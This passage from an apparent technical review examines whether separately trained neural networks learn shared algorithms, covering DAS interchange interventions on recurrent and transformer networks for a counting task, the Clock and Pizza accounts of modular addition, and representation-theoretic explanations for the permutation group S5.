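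Grant, Goodman and McClelland used DAS to search for each variable separately in each network. A swap counted as a success only if every later token that the program determines was correct, so a network would rarely pass by luck.

### Recurrent networks count up and then down

With the alignment map restricted to a rotation, the IIAs for the recurrent networks were as follows, in per cent.

| Network and task | Count (Up-Down) | Phase (Up-Down) | Demo Count (Up-Up) | Resp Count (Up-Up) |
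|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, multi-object | 94.6 | 93.7 | 48.1 | 41.7 |
| GRU, single-object | 90.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 47.7 |
| GRU, same-object | 37.0 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| LSTM, multi-object | 99.3 | 99.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, single-object | 98.9 | 99.1 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| LSTM, same-object | 95.8 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 80.1 |

On the multi-object and single-object tasks, the GRUs and LSTMs both fit Up-Down well and its rival, Up-Up, badly, so the two architectures share an abstraction. A recurrent network needs a running summary of what it has read, and during the response phase the number of responses still to come is enough. Up-Up stores more than that. Grant and colleagues also point to earlier theoretical work suggesting that gradient descent favours solutions in which different parts of a task use the same mechanism, as counting up and counting down do here.

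This conclusion depends on the low Up-Up scores, because Up-Down would also fit a network that kept both counts. Suppose one neuron holds Demo Count, another holds Resp Count, and the network stops when they are equal. The base run above gives (3, 1) and the source run (5, 2). Replacing the base run's difference between the two neurons with the source run's, while keeping the base run's sum, gives (3.5, 0.5). The difference is now 3, so the network produces three more responses, as Up-Down predicts.

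No real input could put that network in a state with half a response token. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that swaps often create such unnatural activity, including swaps made with a version of DAS on a language model with 7 billion weights. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also produce a false fit through an unused pathway, as in the adding network N4.

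The Up-Up scores would probably have been even lower if the two programs never made the same predictions. Demo Count and Count are equal before the trigger, so both programs predict the same result for a swap between two runs that are both stopped in the demonstration phase.

The table gives averages, which reveal more about individual seeds when they are close to 100%. The five multi-object LSTMs average 99.3% for Count, so even the worst must reach at least 96.5%. For the multi-object GRUs, the same arithmetic guarantees only 73%. The same-object GRUs average 37% for Up-Down, which could come from five similar networks, or from two that fit it at 90% and three that hardly fit it at all. Those possibilities have opposite implications for universality.

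The averages also leave out seeds that failed to learn. In an early version of the study, with networks only 20 neurons wide, three of the six same-object LSTMs fell below the required accuracy. Any agreement is therefore only among networks that succeeded, which may vary less than the full set.

Two further experiments support the Up-Down result. In one, GRUs were trained on the multi-object task, and IIA for Count and task accuracy began to rise from 0% at about the same point and levelled off together. So the GRUs did not spend a long period answering correctly by some other method before moving to Up-Down. The low IIA early in training also shows that the rotation could not produce the fit by itself.

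The other experiment tested whether individual neurons would have been enough. One LSTM had two neurons whose activity closely followed the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 39.9%. The errors followed no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one.

Even in the networks that fit best, Count is less exact than a variable in a computer program. In a multi-object GRU, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large and when the source and base counts were far apart. The networks pass through small numbers on the way to every large one, so small numbers are more common both in training and in the search for the rotation. Grant, Goodman and McClelland mention this imbalance as a possible cause but did not test it.

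### Two-layer transformers start again at every token

The transformers solved the same task, but Up-Down did not fit them. IIA for Count was between 11% and 13%. A swap with no effect would give a similar IIA, because the source and base runs have the same count in slightly under 10% of random pairs.

A larger swap confirmed that the transformers were not carrying a running total forward. Grant, Goodman and McClelland replaced the whole hidden state after the first layer at one response token with the state from another sequence. If the transformers carried a running total, it would have to be in that state, because information can move between positions only once more, in the second layer. But the transformers still continued the original sequence correctly 96.4% of the time.

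The paper calls this solution "anti-Markovian". In a Markovian process, the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A recurrent network is Markovian by design. These transformers instead recompute the total from the sequence at each token, as Context-Distributed does.

The paper also proves that the networks could not have carried a running total forward. Each Count depends on the Count before it, and each layer of a transformer can read other positions only from the previous layer's output. If the starting value of 0 is available before the first layer, that layer can produce the Count after one token, the second layer can use it to produce the Count after two, and reaching token t takes t layers. Two layers could therefore carry the total only as far as the second token, in a sequence that may have more than forty.

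The proof assumes that each layer updates the total by one step, so it does not rule out a single layer adding up all the tokens at once, which is what the transformers did. It also does not rule out a running total in a transformer that has more layers than tokens to count, or in one that writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back. A large language model has dozens of layers and can write out its steps, so the result for two-layer networks should not be extended to it.

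For a simplified transformer with one layer and no information about position, the sum is easy to write down. Attention multiplies a vector v from each token by a strength s, adds the results, and divides by the total strength. After n demonstration tokens and m response tokens, this gives

$$\frac{n\,s_D v_D + m\,s_R v_R}{n\,s_D + m\,s_R}.$$

If the two kinds of token make equal and opposite contributions, so that s_D v_D = u and s_R v_R = −u, the numerator is (n − m)u. This is zero exactly when n = m, and the network can use that as its signal to stop. Grant, Goodman and McClelland tested this account by adding or removing single contributions inside the attention step of one-layer transformers, which moved the stopping point as intended every time.

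In the two-layer transformers, they used DAS to look for the value of +1, −1 or 0 that Context-Distributed gives each token. On the multi-object task, the IIA was 88.2% for transformers without position information and 80.0% for those with it. The IIA can fall short of 100% if a network uses position as a shortcut. For example, if the trigger is always the fourth token after three demonstrations, the network can use the trigger's position to determine where to stop, without adding up the token values.

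The researchers blocked the shortcut by scattering meaningless tokens among the demonstrations, so that position no longer revealed the number. The IIAs rose to 98.2% and 93.5%. (These figures are labeled "Same-Object" in the paper's table, but in the text the 93.5% is for this variable-length task.) Position cannot be the whole explanation, since the score also rose by ten points in the networks without explicit position information.

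The recurrent networks and the transformers therefore do not share Up-Down, but they may share a coarser abstraction. In the early version of the study, GRUs also gave each incoming token a numerical value to some degree, regardless of the phase. All three architectures might fit a high-level model that assigns +1 and −1 to the tokens and stops when they cancel out, without specifying whether the sum is carried forward or recomputed. The architectures differ in how they compute the sum, and a two-layer transformer's wiring largely determines how it does so.

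### One kind of token instead of two

Using the same token for demonstration and response doesn't change the arithmetic, but it made the GRUs fit Up-Down much worse. With a rotation, their IIA for Count fell from 94.6% to 37.0%, while the LSTMs' fell only from 99.3% to 95.8%.

A likely reason is that the token alone no longer indicates whether to add or subtract. In the multi-object task, a network can treat every demonstration token as +1 and every response token as −1. In the same-object task, the same token must count as +1 before the trigger and −1 after it, so the update to Count depends on Phase. None of the transformers without position information reached 99% accuracy on this version, which is consistent with it being harder to solve by adding fixed values.

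The change also makes the two recurrent designs look much less alike. The bound in the previous section guarantees that a GRU and an LSTM with these average scores would give the same output on at least 94% of Count swaps in the multi-object task, provided the swaps were drawn in the same way. For the same-object task, it guarantees only 33%. A researcher who had tried only one version would have reached a confident conclusion about whether GRUs and LSTMs share a program, which the other version would have undermined.

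### When both programs fit

Grant, Goodman and McClelland then repeated the search with a looser alignment map. A rotation keeps directions at right angles to each other. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew them, so that the subspaces for different variables need not be perpendicular in the network's own activity. The IIAs, again in per cent, were:

| Network and task | Count (Up-Down) | Phase (Up-Down) | Demo Count (Up-Up) | Resp Count (Up-Up) |
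|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, multi-object | 99.1 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| GRU, single-object | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| GRU, same-object | 99.1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| LSTM, multi-object | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| LSTM, single-object | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| LSTM, same-object | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.0 |

The same-object GRUs now fit Up-Down as well as any other network. But Up-Up, the rival program that had failed under a rotation, now passes too, fitting above 95% in every network except the multi-object GRUs, where it reaches about 92%.

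A made-up network with two neurons shows how both programs can be right. The first neuron holds Count, and the network stops when Count reaches 0 in the response phase, as in Up-Down. The second holds the total number of demonstration tokens, which nothing later reads. After D D D T R, the two neurons hold (2, 3).

An experimenter with a linear map can instead treat the second neuron as Demo Count, and the second minus the first as Resp Count. In the base run, these are 3 and 1. The source run, with five demonstrations and two responses, has neuron values (3, 5), so its Demo Count is 5. Setting Demo Count to 5 in the base run while leaving Resp Count at 1, then converting back to neuron values, gives (4, 5). The network then produces four more responses, as Up-Up predicts.

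Every other swap works too, because each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other. In this network, Up-Up and Up-Down with a memory are the same computation in different coordinates. A rotation can't make the translation. Swapping along a direction at angle θ to the first neuron changes that neuron by

$$\cos^2\theta\;\Delta\text{Count} + \sin\theta\cos\theta\;\Delta\text{Total},$$

where Δ is the difference between source and base. To move Demo Count as Up-Up requires, the multiplier of ΔCount would have to be 0 and that of ΔTotal would have to be 1. But sin θ cos θ is never more than ½.

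Grant, Goodman and McClelland suggest, as a related explanation for their results, that Count is itself a linear combination of Demo Count and Resp Count. If something like this is happening, the recurrent networks seem to keep a record of the total as they count down, which Up-Down doesn't require. A network that didn't keep the total would be in the same state after five demonstrations and two responses as after four and one. Under Up-Up, swapping in Demo Count from one of those runs must have a different effect from swapping it in from the other, so no map could make Up-Up fit such a network perfectly, and the real networks' Up-Up scores are high.

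It also means that the choice between the programs depends on a convention. Under a rotation, the GRUs and LSTMs share Up-Down and fail Up-Up on two of the tasks, but this result assumes that a network stores separate variables at right angles, which nothing in training enforces. It is safer to conclude that these networks share Count. Whether they also share Up-Up's two counters depends on what one accepts as a variable.

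Linear maps are still far more restrictive than the unrestricted maps that can fit any algorithm to almost any network. As a control, the researchers wrote a fourth program, Increment-Up, based partly on a plot of a same-object GRU's activity. It tracks progress towards a fixed target of 20. After four demonstration tokens, it resets its progress to 0 and adds 5 with each response, reaching the target after four responses. The linear map improved this program's fit in the two GRUs they tried, one from each of two tasks, but not to the level of Up-Down.

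Limiting each variable to one dimension makes the linear test stricter and restores some of the difference between the programs. In multi-object GRUs, Count then scores 94.4%, against 75.8% for Demo Count and 83.4% for Resp Count. But Resp Count scores slightly higher than Count in multi-object LSTMs (94.9% against 92.4%) and much higher in same-object GRUs (89.0% against 68%). So the stricter test doesn't identify the same program for all recurrent networks either.

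### Wider networks fit better

GRUs of many widths learned the multi-object task, but the wider ones had higher IIAs for Count under a rotation. Grant, Goodman and McClelland suspect that this is because the directions for two variables are more likely to be close to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions.

One comparison suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because a narrow LSTM still did worse with a linear map, which doesn't need right angles. With one dimension per variable, an LSTM 20 neurons wide reached 82.6% for Count and 84.7% for Phase on the multi-object task, while LSTMs of the study's standard width of 128 averaged 92.4% and 95.5%. The narrow LSTM's figures come from a single seed, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that small networks hold the count less precisely. When the smaller of two networks has a lower IIA, it may therefore be running the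 same program less exactly rather than running a different one.

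## Modular addition: different algorithms or one

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. A network trained on this task receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and n − 1, and must output (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing a + b by n. Researchers can check every input and fully understand the mathematics, so this has become the best-studied test of whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm.

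Researchers still disagree about whether networks learn one algorithm for modular addition or several. A 2023 paper argued that they learn at least two, and two 2025 papers argued that these are versions of a single one. All five authors of the first 2025 paper also worked on the second, so the two aren't independent checks on each other.

Both sides agree on the first step. A network represents each input by an embedding, which is a list of learned values, and these embeddings tend to place the numbers on circles. The number a sits at the point

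$$(\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{n}.$$

The frequency f is the whole number of times the points go round the circle as a increases from 0 to n − 1. With n = 12 and f = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, like the hours on a clock face. With f = 5, they are 150° apart. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

### Two ways to add on a circle

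The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer, adds the two angles. Take 9 + 5 with n = 12 and f = 1. The number 9 is at 270°, which is the point (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, which is (−0.87, 0.5). The network has only the coordinates, so it adds the angles by multiplying and combining them:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b = 0.5$$

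$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b = 0.87$$

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of the number 2. The network then scores each possible answer by how well its point lines up with this one. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from a by values from b. Attention makes this possible because it scales the information from one position by a strength that can depend on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their values.

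The average of the points for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle, halfway from the centre to the edge, in the direction 210°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the same line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. Each of the other answers has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the average (x, y) is on while ignoring which side of the centre it is on. Absolute values are enough for that:

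$$\alpha = |x| - |y| = 0.18, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2} = 0.35.$$

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63°, close to the right answer's 60°. Its projection onto each candidate's direction is 0.40 for 2, 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1. So the Pizza algorithm also gets 9 + 5 right, but by a smaller margin.

The margin depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues give the scores for a candidate answer c, with w = 2πf/n, as

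$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Pizza formula is an approximation, which is why the score of 0.40 above appears as 0.50 in this table.

| Pair that adds up to 2 (mod 12) | Average of the two points | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | (0.75, 0.43) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
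| 9 and 5 | (−0.43, −0.25) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 10 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, where all the lines meet. A Pizza with one circle therefore can't add them. If n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A network can compensate with more circles, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

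### What separated the Clocks from the Pizzas

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition mod 59 and varied what they called the attention rate. At a rate of 0, attention is uniform, so the network adds up what comes from the two inputs, while at a rate of 1, attention is learned as usual. They also varied the width from 32 to 512 and the depth from one layer to four.

They sorted the trained networks with two measures. Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. It is low in a Pizza, where a − b determines the score. Gradient symmetricity is how similarly small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the scores. It is high in a Pizza, because the network adds the embeddings first, and lower in a Clock, where the effect of changing one input depends on the other.

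A typical network with uniform attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.4%. For one with ordinary attention, the figures were 0.85 and 33.4%. As the attention rate rose, the networks changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the growing capacity of the linear layers. By widening the network to 1,024, they obtained a Pizza with fully ordinary attention after several tries.

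They also tested the networks with most of their circles removed. The uniform-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, and its errors depended on a − b, as expected for the Pizza. The ordinary-attention network got 100% right with three circles. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the uniform-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% isn't evidence of a partial Clock, because Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that the Clock formula explained 81% of the variance even in artificial scores generated from a pure Pizza.

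Zhong and colleagues showed that one network can run several Pizzas in parallel, on different circles. They also proposed that a network can use a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. Later papers cite this proposal as an established finding, but the evidence for it was indirect. The measures changed continuously between the two groups, and a mixture of the two algorithms would produce intermediate values.

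Zhong and colleagues classified only some of the networks they trained. Among the transformers that learned the task, 34% of one-layer models and between 6% and 12% of deeper models had embeddings circular enough to classify. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study.

### Neurons as waves

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They started from single neurons in the first layer after the embedding (and after attention, if there is any). According to their model, each of these neurons computes a sum of two waves (with w = 2πf/n, as before),

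$$N(a,b) = \cos\big(w(a-s_a)\big) + \cos\big(w(b-s_b)\big),$$

and then a function called ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The shifts s_a and s_b, also called phases, are the inputs to which the neuron responds most strongly. Its outgoing weights favour the answer s_a + s_b.

Reordering the inputs can make neurons with different frequencies look alike. For example, with n = 59 and f = 15, moving an input by 4 shifts the wave by only 1/59 of a turn, because 15 × 4 is one more than 59. The wave's value then falls only from its peak of 1 to 0.994. Moving the input by 1 shifts the wave by about a quarter of a turn, and its value falls from 1 to about −0.03. So for this neuron, 20 is close to 16 and 24 but far from 21. If we list the numbers in steps of 4, the wave becomes a single slow cycle. McCracken and colleagues reordered the inputs this way for neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and a multilayer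 perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of layers without attention), and the three looked nearly the same.

The proposed algorithm is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a calculation mod n into smaller ones. To add 9 and 5 mod 12, we can work mod 3 and mod 4 separately. The remainders mod 3 are 0 and 2, so the answer is in {2, 5, 8, 11}. The remainders mod 4 are 1 and 1, so it is also in {2, 6, 10}. Only 2 is in both sets, so the answer is 2. Sets like these, whose members all leave the same remainder, are called cosets.

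This doesn't work for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers separated by a fixed step, such as 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 for the neuron above. Each frequency provides evidence that the answer is in such a run, with the strongest evidence at the middle. One frequency narrows down the answer very little, since a wave with f = 15 is positive on 29 of the 59 numbers. The network adds up the evidence from all its frequencies and outputs the number with the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

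They also worked out how many frequencies it needs. Suppose a network has m randomly chosen frequencies and each contributes a Clock-like score, so that the right answer scores m. Then every wrong answer trails by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

With δ about 0.16 and ρ = ½, this simplifies to m > ln n. Five frequencies would then be enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 4,999. The proof is partly heuristic because it relies on an approximation that is poor for many candidate answers, and assumes that every frequency contributes equally, which isn't true of a Pizza when a and b are far apart. It also doesn't show that a network with fewer frequencies must fail.

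McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer with one to four layers, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They then replaced the neurons with fitted waves and checked whether the network still got every sum right. In most combinations, all ten networks still did. Sums of simple waves were enough in every MLP layer and in the first transformer layer, but later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, for values of n up to 4,999 in MLPs and 4,013 in transformers.

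One exception is that in about a quarter of runs, some neurons combined several frequencies, although deleting these neurons in one network barely affected its accuracy. A more important exception is the MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses about n/2 frequencies instead of a handful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a network of this type with 512 neurons used all 11 possible frequencies for n = 23, whereas ln 23 is only 3.1. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

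They also offered an explanation for the strange embeddings that Zhong and colleagues had set aside. Researchers usually plot embeddings along their main directions of variation, two or three at a time. If two of these directions belong to different frequencies, the plot shows a looping curve even though each frequency has its own circle. This explanation is probably right for many of the plots, but it can't account for all the networks Zhong and colleagues excluded, because their circularity measure gives the maximum score to any direction that is a single pure wave, whatever it is plotted against.

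### A disc inside the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. What this group can represent depends on the phases of its neurons. If each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, its value before ReLU is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\varphi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\varphi.$$

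However many neurons the group has, its activity then depends on only two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, and over all pairs of inputs they fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the activity depends on four quantities, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the phases, a layer of such neurons contains one of these two shapes, so it can't contain the circle that a Clock should produce at this point, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same place.

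The theorem rules out the Clock only if the neurons are sums of two waves, so the important test was on the original networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the example Clock and Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a frequency group. This would also be true of a real Clock, but a real Clock's points would form a ring, and the points from both networks filled a disc. The published Clock's neurons were also most active when a and b were close, which was supposed to be the mark of a Pizza.

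They then compared four designs, training 703 networks of each, according to the appendix. Two were transformers, one with uniform attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two were MLPs, one that adds the two embeddings (MLP-Add) and one that places them side by side (MLP-Concat). They recorded the pair of inputs that activated each neuron most, and compared designs using a statistical distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. They also recalculated the two measures from 2023. The distances below are comparable only within a column.

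| Designs compared | Neurons' preferred inputs | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| MLP-Add and uniform attention | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

The two kinds of transformer are nearly the same by the first column. Most neurons in both prefer inputs with a close to b, whereas the preferences of MLP-Concat's neurons are spread over all pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are very close under all metrics, but the last column is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. In their table, they label the 0.78 gap in gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference". They do show that neither of the older measures separates the two kinds of transformer in every case.

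The remaining gap probably comes from a small amount of real multiplication. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry a wave in a + b as well as the two separate waves, as neurons in a Clock would. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity, too weak to turn the whole group into a Clock.

For networks of up to three layers, they used a method from topology that detects holes in a cloud of points. Across 100 seeds per design, the first layer was mostly a disc in MLP-Add and both transformers, and a torus in MLP-Concat. Later layers moved towards a circle, which is the shape of the answers. The method tends to miss small holes, so some of the discs found in later layers may have been rings.

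### Adding the inputs or keeping them apart

These results suggest that networks divide most clearly by whether they add the two embeddings before the first ReLU or keep them apart. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed a "radically different" result when they concatenated the embeddings in a simple MLP, but their main comparison was about attention.

He et al. worked out the adding case in detail, using a network that adds the inputs by design, so each neuron has one phase for both. They replaced ReLU with squaring to simplify the mathematics and showed that each neuron's contribution contains the right signal, multiplied by a Pizza-like factor that depends on a − b, plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase. The noise cancels out over many neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving a large bonus for the right answer and bonuses half as large for 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 mod 23, 14 gets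 the full bonus, and 10 and 18 get half.

They also swapped the activation function of a trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square, and dropped to about 4% with functions such as x or x³, which change sign when their input does. This fits the claim by Zhong and colleagues that the Pizza algorithm depends on absolute values.

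Networks that represent a and b separately don't need equal phases for them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with independent random phases for a and b solve the task with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. Such a network has a torus in its first layer, so its scores don't have to weaken as a and b move apart.

Sager and colleagues trained MLPs with separate weights for the two inputs on addition mod 31, using 13 learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every rule and seed, so none of the networks was a Pizza. By the 2023 criterion, they would all count as Clocks. But a network with a torus would score just as high, since its output doesn't depend on a − b either, and MLP-Concat does score high. High distance irrelevance can therefore rule out a Pizza, but it doesn't show that the network adds angles as a Clock does.

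Sager and colleagues conclude that all their networks share one wave-based algorithm, although the number of neurons effectively in use ranged from about 123 to 254 out of 256. But the standard formula explained only 42% to 68% of the variance in the scores for most learning rules. In their reference networks, the unexplained part was only weakly correlated between seeds (0.235), so it was probably not a second shared algorithm, though it could include computations specific to each seed.

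### How much of the agreement is built into the definition

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is abstract enough to cover every network discussed so far. This is partly because McCracken and colleagues have identified what the networks have in common, and partly because their description is so loose that any successful network would fit it.

Their central theorem is that first-layer neurons respond to approximate cosets. They acknowledge in an appendix that any neuron shaped like a wave satisfies this, so the theorem adds nothing to the observation that the neurons are waves. It would also hold for neurons of other shapes, such as square waves, which jump between two levels. A square-wave neuron would be active on a run of evenly spaced numbers, just like a smooth one, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves can solve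 the task too.

For later layers, the theorem shows only that neurons respond to linear combinations of approximate cosets. The runs {12, 16, 20} and {12, 16, 20, 24} are both approximate cosets for n = 59, and subtracting the first from the second leaves only 24. Combining runs in this way can produce any pattern of responses, so the theorem rules none out.

McCracken and colleagues also count opposite results as support for their theory. When n was 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, and the paper presents this as strong evidence that they approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When n was 91, which is 7 × 13, MLPs trained from 100,000 seeds showed no such preference. The paper calls this strong evidence too, because it makes composite numbers look like primes. The theory didn't predict when each result should occur;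 if it had, either might be informative.

The problem is worse for the claim that covers all four designs. MLP-Concat differed clearly from the others, yet Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as computing the same map from a torus to a circle by a different route. The torus is the set of all pairs of input angles and the circle is the set of answers, so the map is modular addition itself. Any network that places its inputs and answers on circles and gets the sums right must compute this map, just as every network that adds three digits correctly fits a causal model with no intermediate variables. McCracken and colleagues come close to conceding this when they place their own algorithm at the "computational" level of the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which concerns what problem a system solves, whereas the dispute was about how networks solve it.

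Three other results could have counted against the case. Replacing neurons with fitted waves didn't ruin the networks' accuracy, and the number of frequencies grew in proportion to n in only one design. The published Clock contained a disc rather than a ring, so the claim that uniform and ordinary attention lead to entirely different algorithms now looks wrong, at least for one-layer transformers. Transformers with the two kinds of attention seem to start in the same way and differ in how much multiplication they add. The evidence doesn't support extending this to MLP-Concat, which keeps information that the other designs lose when they add the embeddings.

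Even the agreement on circles may depend heavily on how researchers train these networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares a circular arrangement of the answers with one that spreads them as far apart as possible in many dimensions. Spreading them out improves the training loss by only a bounded amount, however many answers there are. The circle lowers the weight decay penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. So the circle is the better solution when weight decay is above a certain strength. The theory covers a single circle, whereas real networks usually have several. But the networks in the Clock and Pizza dispute were all trained with a penalty on large weights, so their shared circles are weak evidence about whether learners without that penalty would form circles too.

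### The missing interchange test

No published study appears to have run interchange interventions with one common high-level model on both kinds of transformer. The existing evidence comes from weights, gradients, the geometry of activations, and experiments that delete or replace parts of a network. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, they gave each neuron roughly the value it already had on that input, so the experiment doesn't test how later layers would respond to a value from another input.

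The table of pairs that add up to 2 suggests a test. Suppose the high-level model has one variable for each frequency, which records the position of a + b on that frequency's circle. An experimenter could run a network on a base input and replace its activity for one frequency with the activity from a source input, first 1 + 1 and then 4 + 10. If later layers receive only the sum, as in a Clock, both swaps should change the scores in the same way. If they receive the Pizza's average, the swap from 4 + 10 should remove almost all of that frequency's evidence. With n = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the experimenter would use a nearly opposite pair.

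A second high-level model could add the Pizza's weakening factor. The disc was found in both networks, so this model should fit both kinds of transformer better than the first model does. If it fitted only those with uniform attention, the 2023 distinction would hold. The number of dimensions allowed in the DAS search would also matter. A disc occupies two dimensions and a torus four, so a search restricted to two could miss part of what MLP-Concat uses.

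*Arithmetic in the Wild*, the nearest existing experiment, used interchange interventions to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and found that it relies on ordinary base-10 addition. The small networks could hardly have learned this method, because they receive each number as a single symbol with no digits.

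## Permutation groups: one explanation checked on a hundred networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of reversible operations where doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The group S5 consists of the 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five things, such as cards in a row. A network trained on S5 receives two permutations, a and b, and must output ab, the permutation that has the same effect as b followed by a. Unlike in modular addition, the order matters. If b swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and a swaps those in places 2 and 3, then ab moves the first card to place 3, but ba moves it to place 2.

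Three teams have studied how small networks do this. The first two reached different explanations, although they studied networks of the same design. The third reconciled the two explanations, tested the combined one on 100 networks, and found that it held for only about half of them.

### Permutations as matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their explanation on representation theory, which replaces the operations of a group with matrices. A permutation of five cards corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, and multiplying the matrices for permutations a and b gives the matrix for ab. Reordering five numbers never changes their sum, so one of the five dimensions carries no information about the permutation. Removing it leaves 4 × 4 matrices called the standard representation.

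The standard representation can't be split into smaller representations, so it is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. S5 has seven irreps. The smallest useful one, the sign irrep, assigns +1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Others use matrices with four, five or six rows. In modular addition, the irreps are the frequencies from the previous section.

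The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries.

The diagonal sum is highest when c equals ab, because the two then cancel out. For the standard irrep, the sum is the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2. A network can run the algorithm on several irreps at once and add the scores.

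Their main example, a network with 128 hidden neurons, used the sign and standard irreps. The algorithm's predicted scores for these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and removing the remaining variation did not worsen performance. Seven neurons were used for the sign irrep, 119 were used for the standard irrep, and two were never active. Deleting the part of the activity that carried the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss from guessing (4.8).

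The evidence was weakest for the multiplication step. Entries of the matrix for ab accounted for 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, compared with 76.7% for the separate matrices of a and b.

### Weak and strong universality

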